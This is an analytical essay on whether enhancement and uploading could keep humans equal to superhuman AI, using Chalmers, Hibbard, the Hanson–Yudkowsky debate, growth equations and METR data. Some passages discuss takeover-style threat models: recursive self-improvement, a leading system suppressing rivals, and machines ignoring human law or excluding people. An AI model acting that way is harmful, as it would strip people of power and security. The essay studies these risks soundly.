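# Whether human enhancement and uploading could keep people equal to superhuman AI and to one another

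## What equality and keeping up mean here

Human enhancement is any change that raises a person's mental abilities, whether through a drug, an altered gene, a device in the brain or a computer program. Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed both as ways for people to keep up with superhuman AI, meaning AI systems that outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work. The same technologies could also make people less equal to one another. Intelligence helps produce more intelligence, so people who start ahead or improve faster may get further and further ahead.

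An engineer might enhance herself every three years, each time paying for the best procedure on offer and coming out noticeably sharper, and more capable than the colleagues who declined. If the AI system her firm uses gets a new version every four months, it goes through nine versions between her procedures. Whether she is keeping up depends on how much each version adds and on what she hoped to keep: her job, her vote, her grasp of what the system is doing, or her safety if its owners' interests conflict with hers. She could easily keep some of these and lose the others.

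### Where the question comes from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

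The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several ways it might arrive, including links between humans and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought amplifying people was very likely the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Since 1993, however, the large gains have come from machines, and people have gained mostly by using them.

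Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was more concerned with the gap between people. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, he observed that natural humans all have roughly the same intelligence. English speakers can learn French, for example, and people share the same daily skills. Differences in ability affect how people do at school and at work, but no community speaks a language that ordinary outsiders can't learn. Hibbard expected this rough equality to end once people could buy larger brains and use them to earn more wealth. The most intelligent would then speak languages that others could never learn, and most people would lose any say in social decisions.

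### The routes

Drugs such as stimulants alter the brain's chemistry for some hours and then wear off. They are cheap and easy to stop, but any improvement is limited to what a person's existing brain can do.

Genetic enhancement means choosing among embryos by their predicted traits, or editing DNA. It would mainly benefit people not yet born, so an enhancement that parents choose this year would reach the workplace in about two decades.

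A brain implant passes signals directly between neurons and a computer. It requires surgery, and most current users have paralysis or another serious condition. Some people hope implants will give healthy users a faster connection to machines.

AI assistance leaves the brain as it is. A person hands part of a task to an AI system, then steers it and checks the result. This is already widespread, but the added ability depends on which system the person can get and lasts only as long as they have access to it.

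Uploading would move the mind off the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the form that many expect first, in which technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a simulation. Nobody has done this with a human brain. A working upload could run faster on faster hardware and be copied like any other file.

### Four kinds of equality

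Two people have equal status if they have the same basic moral and legal standing. They have equal access if they can obtain the same enhancements. They have equal ability if they are about equally intelligent, and equal power if each can protect their own interests in bargaining, politics or conflict. Arguments about enhancement often switch from one of these meanings to another, though two people can be equal in any one sense and unequal in another.

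People in human societies ordinarily have equal status without having equal abilities. A leading physicist can work out far more than a man with advanced dementia, but the law protects both from robbery in the same terms. People can also have power over others who are more able. The heir to a company may understand little of what its engineers do and still be able to dismiss them, because ownership gives the heir that right and courts enforce it.

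Equal access to a technology does not guarantee equal power. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a corporation named Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. The companions all connect to one central server, which learns a detailed model of human society from their conversations, including who influences whom, which ideas will spread, and how to promote a public policy that suits the company. Every customer has the same product, but the company has far more power than any of them.

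An upload could equal a person in ability without having equal power. Chalmers supposes that someone copies a man called Dave into a computer and leaves his brain intact. The copy, DigiDave, reasons exactly as well as the biological Dave. Yet Chalmers writes that it is natural to hold that only the biological Dave keeps the rights to Dave's possessions, which would leave DigiDave with no property at the start. DigiDave's status would also be in doubt, because some philosophers hold that nothing nonbiological can be conscious, and a legislature that agreed with them might give him no standing.

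Power is the hardest of the four to secure by declaration, because much of it comes from being needed. In a 2022 passage quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that workers lose economic and political bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for their labour. He argues that workers can still insist on a share of the value when machines extend what they can do. On this account, workers could keep every legal right they have today and still lose bargaining power, because a strike would no longer harm anyone.

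### Which gap, and how to measure it

The gap between humans and AI and the gap among humans can move in opposite directions. If a cheap AI assistant helps weak performers most while AI systems themselves keep improving, its users become more equal to one another but fall further behind AI. If instead a thousand rich people upload themselves and keep pace with AI, they close their own gap with it but open a new one between themselves and everyone else. They would be posthumans, meaning beings that are descended or copied from humans and have abilities far beyond those of any present human.

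A gap can also grow by one measure and shrink by another. Suppose one analyst solves 10 problems a day and her rival solves 20, and some years later she solves 40 and the rival 60. The ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.5, but the absolute difference has risen from 10 to 20. If the two compete for shares of a fixed budget, the ratio is probably the better measure. With Hibbard's unlearnable languages, what matters is the threshold for following the discussion, and halving the ratio doesn't help someone who still can't follow it.

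The ratio and the difference between people can both grow at once, even among colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much the company's own researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. At list prices, the median researcher's use reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% in a month, while use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000, up 105%. The ratio between the two therefore rose from about 7.6 to 9.6, and the difference from roughly $9,700 to $20,600 a day. These figures measure consumption, and a heavy user may be wasting much of it, so they do not show that ability diverged in the same way.

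Intelligence is harder to put on such a scale. IQ scores compare a person with a population average and have no true zero, so "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Most measures of progress therefore count something more concrete, such as tasks completed, money earned or time saved.

### How fast the machines are moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the system should succeed half the time. The METR paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the best horizon at about 50 minutes and its doubling time at about seven months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant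 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. Some of the speed already comes from AI. Another METR report that month found that development at the AI company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

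The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A more serious doubt is that the tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data from inside OpenAI and Google on real work, where horizons are far shorter and have grown more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's numbers support his claim that horizons are shorter. In October its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to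 four hours, which puts the 50% horizon at a few hours, far below 27 hours. But the same success rate had been 23% in March, so progress on the messier work is also quick.

If the length of tasks the AI system can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in the three years between the engineer's procedures. At each procedure, the system would handle tasks about a thousand times as long as it could at the previous one. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the factor would be about 35. Neither factor measures intelligence, since a task a thousand times as long is not a thousand times as hard. At the current rate, a person who always stayed exactly one year behind the system would handle tasks about a tenth as long, and the absolute difference would keep growing.

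### Chalmers's four options

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) asks what place people could have in a world with superintelligent machines, by which he means machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He finds four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Chalmers sets extinction aside as obviously undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. In isolation, people would have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side or the other lives in a virtual world. He expects many people to find this unattractive, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. Inferiority means that people share a world with the machines but not as their equals. He doubts that this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously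 faster than people do, and he thinks it threatens to make human lives much less significant. These concerns would be less serious if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but even then he would much rather be their peer.

The remaining option is integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves by enhancing their brains, or by uploading and then enhancing the upload. Vinge had also been drawn to this idea. He imagined a universe where benevolent gods granted every safe human wish, and remarked that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them.

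The case against inferiority is weaker than the case against extinction, and it doesn't distinguish between several kinds of equality. People could be less able than the machines, have no rights against them, or have no means of enforcing those rights. Someone who cared mainly about status and security might accept lower ability if their rights were secure and enforceable. Chalmers gives a reason to doubt that they would be. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

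Chalmers writes that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." If he is right, drugs and genetic enhancement can narrow the gap for a while but cannot close it, since both leave a person thinking with neurons. An implant or an AI assistant may be very useful, but it doesn't make the brain itself faster. Uploading removes the limit on speed, but speed alone may not be enough. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. An upload's mind would need to be reworked as well as sped up, and the more it was reworked, the less it might resemble the original person. Chalmers is unsure whether a person survives destructive uploading, and says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

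He also assumes in his list that all humans will share one fate. If integration is expensive or frightening, only some people will choose it, and for the rest, inferiority would mean living beneath posthumans as well as machines.

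## When compounding gains widen a gap: growth models

Hibbard forecast that people will stop being roughly equal in intelligence. In Hibbard's 2011 account, a person's intelligence will depend on how large a brain they can afford, and their wealth will depend on their intelligence. Someone slightly ahead earns slightly more, buys a slightly larger brain and then earns more again. This growth compounds because people use their intelligence, or the wealth it earns, to gain more intelligence. Hibbard thought the machines that serve different people might diverge too, in which case a gap could grow between two neighbours even if neither had surgery.

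Hibbard concluded that the loop will drive intelligence levels apart, but that depends on how much income rises with brain size. Suppose a woman and a man spend the same share of their income on enlarging their brains, at the same price, and her brain is twice the size of his. If she earns exactly twice as much, both brains grow by the same percentage each year and hers stays twice as large. If she earns only 1.5 times as much, she still adds more brain each year than he does, but his grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio between them falls. The ratio rises only if doubling a person's brain size more than doubles their income.

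One equation covers all of these cases: dI/dt = k·I^r. I is intelligence on some scale, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The number k measures how easy a particular mind is to improve. The returns exponent, r, sets how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. If r is 0, the speed is the same at every level. If r is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling the level quadruples it.

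### A head start

Suppose two people both have k = 1 and start at levels 1 and 2. The table shows the levels they reach for four values of r. The last row stops early because the leader's level exceeds the scale soon afterwards.

| r | Time | Follower | Leader | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 121 | 130 | 1.08 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 485 million | 970 million | 2 | 485 million |
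| 2 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 100 | 51 | 98 |

With r = 1/2, the square root of each person's intelligence rises by half a unit per unit of time. By time 20 the square roots are 11 and 11.41, so their intelligence levels are 121 and about 130. The leader began with twice the follower's intelligence and now has only 8% more, but the absolute difference has grown from 1 to more than 9.

When r = 2, the reciprocal of intelligence, 1/I, falls at a constant rate of one unit per unit of time. The leader's 1/I starts at 1/2 and reaches zero at time 0.5, when the leader's intelligence becomes infinite. At that moment the follower's intelligence has only reached 2, the level at which the leader began.

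*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth of this last kind, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. It distinguishes this from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In the equation above, the absolute speed of progress keeps rising whenever r is above 0, but intelligence reaches infinity in finite time only if r is above 1. When r is between 0 and 1, the ratio between two people with the same k shrinks even as progress accelerates. So evidence that AI is speeding up its own development does not by itself show that a small lead will become a large one.

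Chalmers accepts that physical law limits how intelligent a mind can become, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near that limit.

For every value of r, the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, equal to the time the path takes to go from 1 to 2. With r = 1 the delay is 0.69 units of time, and with r = 2 it is 0.5. The exponent therefore affects the gap mostly by changing how much the leader gains during the delay. If AI ability doubles once a year, a rival three months behind has 84% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, the same rival has one eighth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly concludes that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome among AI companies more likely, because it would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

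### A faster improver

People and machines are unlikely to have the same k, partly because their improvements take different amounts of time to pay off. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback depends on how much a more capable system raises research productivity, how much of that gain survives the development process, and how long it takes to return as a better system. The delay would matter a great deal even if the gains were identical. Suppose the engineer gains 10% from a procedure every three years, and her firm's AI system gains 10% from a replacement every four months. After nine years, three procedures have made her 33% more capable, and 27 replacements have made the AI system 13 times as capable.

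When r is below 1 and one party has a permanent advantage in k, the ratio between their intelligence levels settles at (k1/k2)^(1/(1−r)) rather than widening forever, where k1 belongs to the faster improver. With r = 1/2 and k1 twice k2, the limit is 4. The starting levels do not appear in the formula, so a head start eventually stops mattering. With the same r, if a person begins at 2 with k = 1 and a machine begins at 1 with k = 2, the machine overtakes at time 0.83. By time 20 the machine has reached 441 and the person 130, and the ratio is still rising toward 4.

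A fourfold ratio might be tolerable, but the ratio depends heavily on r. With the same twofold advantage in k, it settles at 32 if r is 0.8 and at 1,024 if r is 0.9. At r = 1, it grows exponentially at the rate k1 − k2 for as long as the two keep improving.

Enhancement mostly changes the starting level. A drug or a better set of genes might move a person from 2 to 3, which would delay the point at which the machine overtakes them but wouldn't change where the ratio ends up. To change that, enhancement would have to raise k, by making each further improvement to the brain easier or quicker than the last. Chalmers thinks enhanced people could begin an intelligence explosion, since they might discover methods of enhancement that ordinary people would miss. But he suspects this kind of enhancement would be at best a first stage, given the limits of biological brains.

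### The proportionality thesis and the obstacles to it

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that keeps such a process going, holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this assumption, if a system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that successor can design one 10% more intelligent still. About 49 such steps would multiply intelligence by a hundred.

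The thesis describes the gain per generation but not how long a generation takes. Growth is exponential, as with r = 1, if every generation takes equally long, and faster if better designers also work faster. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience it. Once AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, which is the r = 2 curve in steps. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

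The thesis may be false. Chalmers describes a sequence in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain and then to a 2.5% gain. If the halving continued forever, intelligence would rise by only about 21% in total. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of what he calls structural obstacles. The others are that human intelligence may lie near an upper limit, and that people may not be quite intelligent enough to design anything more intelligent than themselves. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit.

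Chalmers argues against diminishing returns by noting that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to produce a large difference in what gets designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The example gives the argument some support, but Turing relied on mathematics and engineering that many other people had developed. We can infer little from it about how much faster a field would move if everyone in it became 10% more able.

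Chalmers also lists correlation obstacles, where one ability improves itself without improving others. Machines might keep getting better at programming, for example, without getting better at solving social problems, waging war or making peace. People could then fall far behind machines in some abilities and stay close in others, and the gap in power would depend on which abilities mattered in a conflict. This protection might not last, because Chalmers expects self-improving systems at least to get better at building other systems with the missing abilities.

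Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, meaning that people or machines may be able to build more intelligent successors but choose not to. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the US military would not try to prevent such systems. They reasoned that prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

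If machines and people eventually reach the same limit on ability, the slower of the two can catch up. But a limit that applies only to biological brains guarantees that people will be left behind.

### Learning from the leader

Everyone in these examples improves alone. In practice, those behind also gain from the leader through copying, trade or teaching, and these gains are called spillovers. A student can learn calculus from others instead of rediscovering it, and a person who works with a more intelligent machine may learn from it.

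A spillover is easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's intelligence divided by the follower's, so that x is 0 when they are equal and 2.3 when the leader is ten times ahead. Let g1 and g2 be the rates at which leader and follower would grow alone. Suppose that learning from the leader adds s·x to the follower's growth rate, where s is the rate of spillover, so the follower learns faster when it is further behind. Then dx/dt = (g1 − g2) − s·x. The gap stops changing when learning offsets the leader's advantage in growth rate, at x = (g1 − g2)/s.

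Suppose a machine improves at a rate of 1.0 a year, which multiplies its ability by about 2.7 each year, while people on their own improve at 0.02, or about 2% a year. With s = 0.5, x settles at 1.96 and the machine stays about 7 times ahead. People's ability then grows at the same percentage rate as the machine's, but the absolute difference still increases every year.

A follower in this position depends on the leader for almost all its growth. Of its annual growth rate of 1.0, it generates 0.02 itself and gets 0.98 from spillovers. If the machine's owners cut off access, the ratio would rise from 7 to about 19 within a year.

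The ratio is also very sensitive to s, the rate of spillover. Doubling s to 1.0 lowers the ratio to 2.7, and halving it to 0.25 raises it to 50. A faster leader also raises the ratio. METR's time horizon for AI systems has lately been doubling every 3.6 months, and if the machine's ability did the same with s still at 0.5, it would settle at about 98 times people's ability. People would be about two years behind at either the original growth rate or this faster one, because when the follower's own growth is small, the delay is close to 1/s years however fast the leader grows.

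Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why poor countries sometimes catch up with rich ones. *A "technology-gap approach to cumulative growth"* (Castellacci, 2001) presents a model in which productivity in a leading country grows only through its own innovation, while a lagging country also gains from technology developed abroad, in proportion to how far behind it is. Infrastructure and other features of the lagging country's economy affect how much of this potential gain it realises. Because the gain rises linearly with the gap, the gap has a resting point, as in the equation above.

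### Falling too far behind to learn

A straight line is optimistic because it implies that the follower keeps learning faster as the gap grows, no matter how large it gets. A chess beginner learns a lot from a good club player but much less from a world champion's unexplained moves. Hibbard's languages, which ordinary people could never learn, are a more extreme case.

We can allow for this by replacing the spillover term s·x with s·x·e^(−x/c). The two terms are nearly equal when the gap x is small. As x grows, learning under the new term rises to a peak at x = c and then falls toward zero, so c represents the follower's capacity to learn from someone far ahead. At the peak, the spillover is s·c/e, where e is about 2.718. If the leader's advantage, g1 − g2, is larger than that, the follower can't learn fast enough at any distance, and no stable gap exists.

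With s = 0.5 and c = 2, the follower can gain at most about 0.37 a year from spillovers. The machine in the earlier example has an advantage of 0.98, so its lead grows without limit instead of staying at 7 times. People could prevent this only if c were at least 5.3, which means their learning would have to keep speeding up until the machine was about 200 times ahead of them.

Even when the leader's advantage is smaller, the gap can grow forever. With an advantage of only 0.3, a follower who starts close behind settles at a point where the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. A second balance point, at a ratio of about 35, is unstable. Anyone who falls further behind than that learns too little to recover, and the gap keeps growing. A temporary exclusion, such as a few years in which only one group could obtain a technology, might therefore have permanent effects.

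The economist Bart Verspagen published this equation in 1991 to model countries. Wamae (2006), in *Why Technological Spillovers elude Developing Countries*, states it in terms of the knowledge held by a leading North and a lagging South, whose capacity to learn depends on education and infrastructure. Wamae then lets that capacity change. Training more people in technical skills raises it, but a wider gap lowers it by leading more skilled people to emigrate. In a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, a country where 1% of people have technical skills catches up only if the leader starts no more than about 1.5 times ahead. A similar loss of skilled people could occur within a population if its most able members uploaded themselves and stopped working with everyone else.

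Large income gaps between countries have rarely closed. *Catching-Up in a Globalised Context* (Verspagen and Kaltenberg, 2015) examined income per person from 1950 to 2008 in countries with more than a million people. Income grew by 3.0% a year at the 80th percentile of the distribution and by 1.0% at the 20th, which over 58 years roughly triples the ratio between them. From 2000 to 2008, the middle of the distribution grew faster than the top, at 3.6% against 3.0%, but the 20th percentile grew by just 0.8%. Only four countries climbed three fifths of the way up the ranking: China, South Korea, Taiwan, and Oman, whose rise came from oil.

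In *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, a study of 179 economies between 1950 and 2019, Parello and Venturini (2025) found that a lagging country benefits from the knowledge embodied in the leader's capital only if its own capital per worker is at least roughly a quarter of the American level. In their model, the cost of adopting foreign technology rises with the gap, so a country too far behind cannot profit from it. A country very close to the frontier may not adopt it either, because the remaining gain is too small to cover the cost. It then grows as fast as the leader but stays permanently somewhat poorer.

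People in a poor country have the same kind of brain as people in a rich one, and schooling can raise their capacity to learn. Schooling may not be enough when the gap is between people and superhuman machines. An implant or a drug that did little to help a person match the machine's own rate of improvement could still be valuable if it raised c, because the person could then learn from the machine for longer.

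### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who shares the gains

One of the main disputes in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) was over how much a leader's gains spread. The book collects an exchange they held mostly on blogs in late 2008. Hanson expected trade, imitation and leaks to keep any one AI project from getting far ahead of the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself and keep most of the benefit.

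*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "FOOM" as a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI system far more intelligent than anything else around. He expected this speed because researchers have so far improved their tools and theories while their brains stayed the same, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would also improve its own ability to make improvements. He predicted that its progress would be flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

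Hanson summarised part of this argument as the claim that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If a faster growth rate means a larger k, the claim holds as long as r is 1 or less. Above 1, a head start can outweigh a larger k. With r = 2, someone who starts at 3 with k = 1 reaches infinity at time 0.33, while a machine that starts at 1 with k = 2 does so at 0.5. Explosive growth would thus favour whoever was ahead when it began, which could in principle be an enhanced person.

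Hanson doubted that the gains would stay in one place. To show why, he imagined UberTool, a company that makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team had a large lead in a technology that later changed the world, and was using it to improve its own work. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson explained that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

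Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when earlier wins help bring later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, or when competitors share standards or buy supplies from one another. Farming and industry produced less unequal results among competitors than the origin of life did, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

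Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would have difficulty sharing what they learn. Two systems that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concepts of it, and neither can simply load the other's. Sharing is harder still if their designs differ. He concluded that a system can improve its own code much more easily than it can sell the improvement to another. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then converge on common standards. He argued that those who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough to build on one another's work.

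AI development has mostly gone as Hanson expected. Developers now adapt one another's published models and train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Companies can still keep their best models and methods secret, so they partly control how fast advances spread. Sharing advances between AI systems also doesn't help a brain absorb them.

Yudkowsky argued separately that even if AI systems traded knowledge freely, the barrier to sharing improvements would be enormous for uploads and essentially absolute for biological humans, because the human brain is undocumented and was never designed for upgrades. People would be like "a country that no one can invest in". In the technology-gap models, s and c would both be close to zero. His argument goes too far if it includes ordinary teaching, since people can learn facts and methods from a machine without having their brains modified. It is more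 convincing for abilities that depend on the brain's speed or structure.

The usual economic reply is that people could still trade, because even a less productive worker has something worth selling. Yudkowsky answered that trade takes time and effort, and that a machine thinking thousands of times faster than a person would not spend a subjective year explaining an idea to someone who would barely understand it and reply slowly and probably wrongly.

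Hanson's answer relied on ownership more than on learning. AI developers could exchange shares in one another's projects, and property rights would protect people who were no longer productive. He argued that AI systems would respect those rights because they would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky thought that machines without humane values could easily agree to exclude people from the system. Hanson replied that it is hard to coordinate against one group while preserving the institutions that everyone else depends on. If Hanson is right, people could fall ever further behind in ability and still share in the wealth, as long as courts enforced their claims.

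Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*, where he gives fifteen reasons for doubting a local explosion. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces them in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. One is that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and another is that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. Both count against Chalmers's use of Turing. But when a reader complained that the sources Hanson cited were much weaker than his assertions, Muehlhauser agreed.

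### Choosing a scale and a value for r

All these results depend on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an explosion works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. With r = 1, for example, the leader stays twice as intelligent as the other person, while the absolute difference between them grows exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, both people's intelligence rises at a constant rate and the gap stays the same.

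Changing the scale can also make two models look more different than they are. Yudkowsky proposed the equation dy/dt = e^y for a civilisation of uploads running on the computers that it designs. If y is the logarithm of computing power, this is the r = 2 case on a different scale, even though e^y grows faster than any power of y. Hanson objected that specialists had tested standard growth models for decades, but not Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that the specialists' experience was entirely with humans.

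*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* avoids part of the problem by treating capability as a local measure of research ability rather than a universal scale of intelligence. Another way to avoid it is to measure gaps in time. If a person can do today what the machine could do two years ago, she is two years behind on any scale that ranks their abilities in the same order. But this measure doesn't show how much harm the machine could do to her with a two-year lead.

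The exponent is uncertain as well. Yudkowsky later identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, and those returns need not stay constant as intelligence rises. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a measure called frontier hardness, which is how much the productivity of direct improvement efforts falls as capability advances. A system might have explosive returns while easy discoveries remain and poor returns afterwards.

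Suppose that r is 2 and that intelligence cannot rise above 100. The leader, who starts at 2, reaches this ceiling at time 0.49, when the follower, who starts at 1, is still at 1.96. The follower reaches it at time 0.99, and the two are equal from then on. But when the leader reaches the ceiling, they are 51 times as intelligent as the follower, and they could use the time before the follower catches up to stop the follower from rising any further.

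## Measured returns to intelligence

The returns exponent determines whether a small lead becomes a large one. Nobody has watched a mind redesign itself over many generations, so researchers estimate the exponent from processes that partly resemble self-improvement, such as the evolution of the human brain, the history of chess programs and computer chips, and recent progress in AI software.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

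In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the additional thinking a mind gains by using its existing thinking to make its brain larger, faster or better designed.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the average to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI system, the slow step might be building new chip factories, and a system that improved by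 rewriting its own software could skip it.

Yudkowsky described what would happen at different levels of return. If the return is below 1, the process dies out. This could happen if most problems demand exponentially more computing for each further gain, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do only logarithmically more work than one. Attempts to enhance people would also disappoint, because most intelligence would be impossible to reproduce or not worth reproducing. If the return is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. If it is far above 1 and arrives quickly, a single system could leave everyone else behind.

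Yudkowsky's evidence for a high return came partly from brain evolution. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more natural selection than the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a fuller analysis led to roughly the same conclusion. He combined it with the point he had made against Hanson, that an AI system could use its gains to build itself a better brain, which people have never done.

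The fossil record is evidence against steeply diminishing returns between apes and humans. It provides little evidence about minds above the human level, and it reflects how hard each step was to evolve. Some steps that were hard to evolve may be easy to engineer, and the reverse. Yudkowsky also listed chess programs and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that people had interpreted in different ways. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it assumed, so that they could test the curves against history and rule some out.

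### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) reads the same history as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast they could improve from there. Rapid growth often flattens out. World population growth, for example, slowed after a famous 1960 model projected that the population would reach infinity in 2026.

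Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s. In the chip industry, research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

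The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of transistors, even as ideas became harder to find. Progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to do the research and twice as many transistors had been worth twice as many researchers. AI systems, unlike those chips, can increasingly do research, so declining research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

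Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same speed, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. AI development depends on energy, mining and factories, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. For the digital part of the work, the limit depends on how much people still have to do. If their share falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

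He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

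The strength of this objection depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad invited those who disagreed with him to find a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and METR's steadily doubling time horizon is now a candidate. But companies have also been increasing their spending on AI exponentially, so the time horizon alone doesn't show how much progress a fixed amount of effort would produce.

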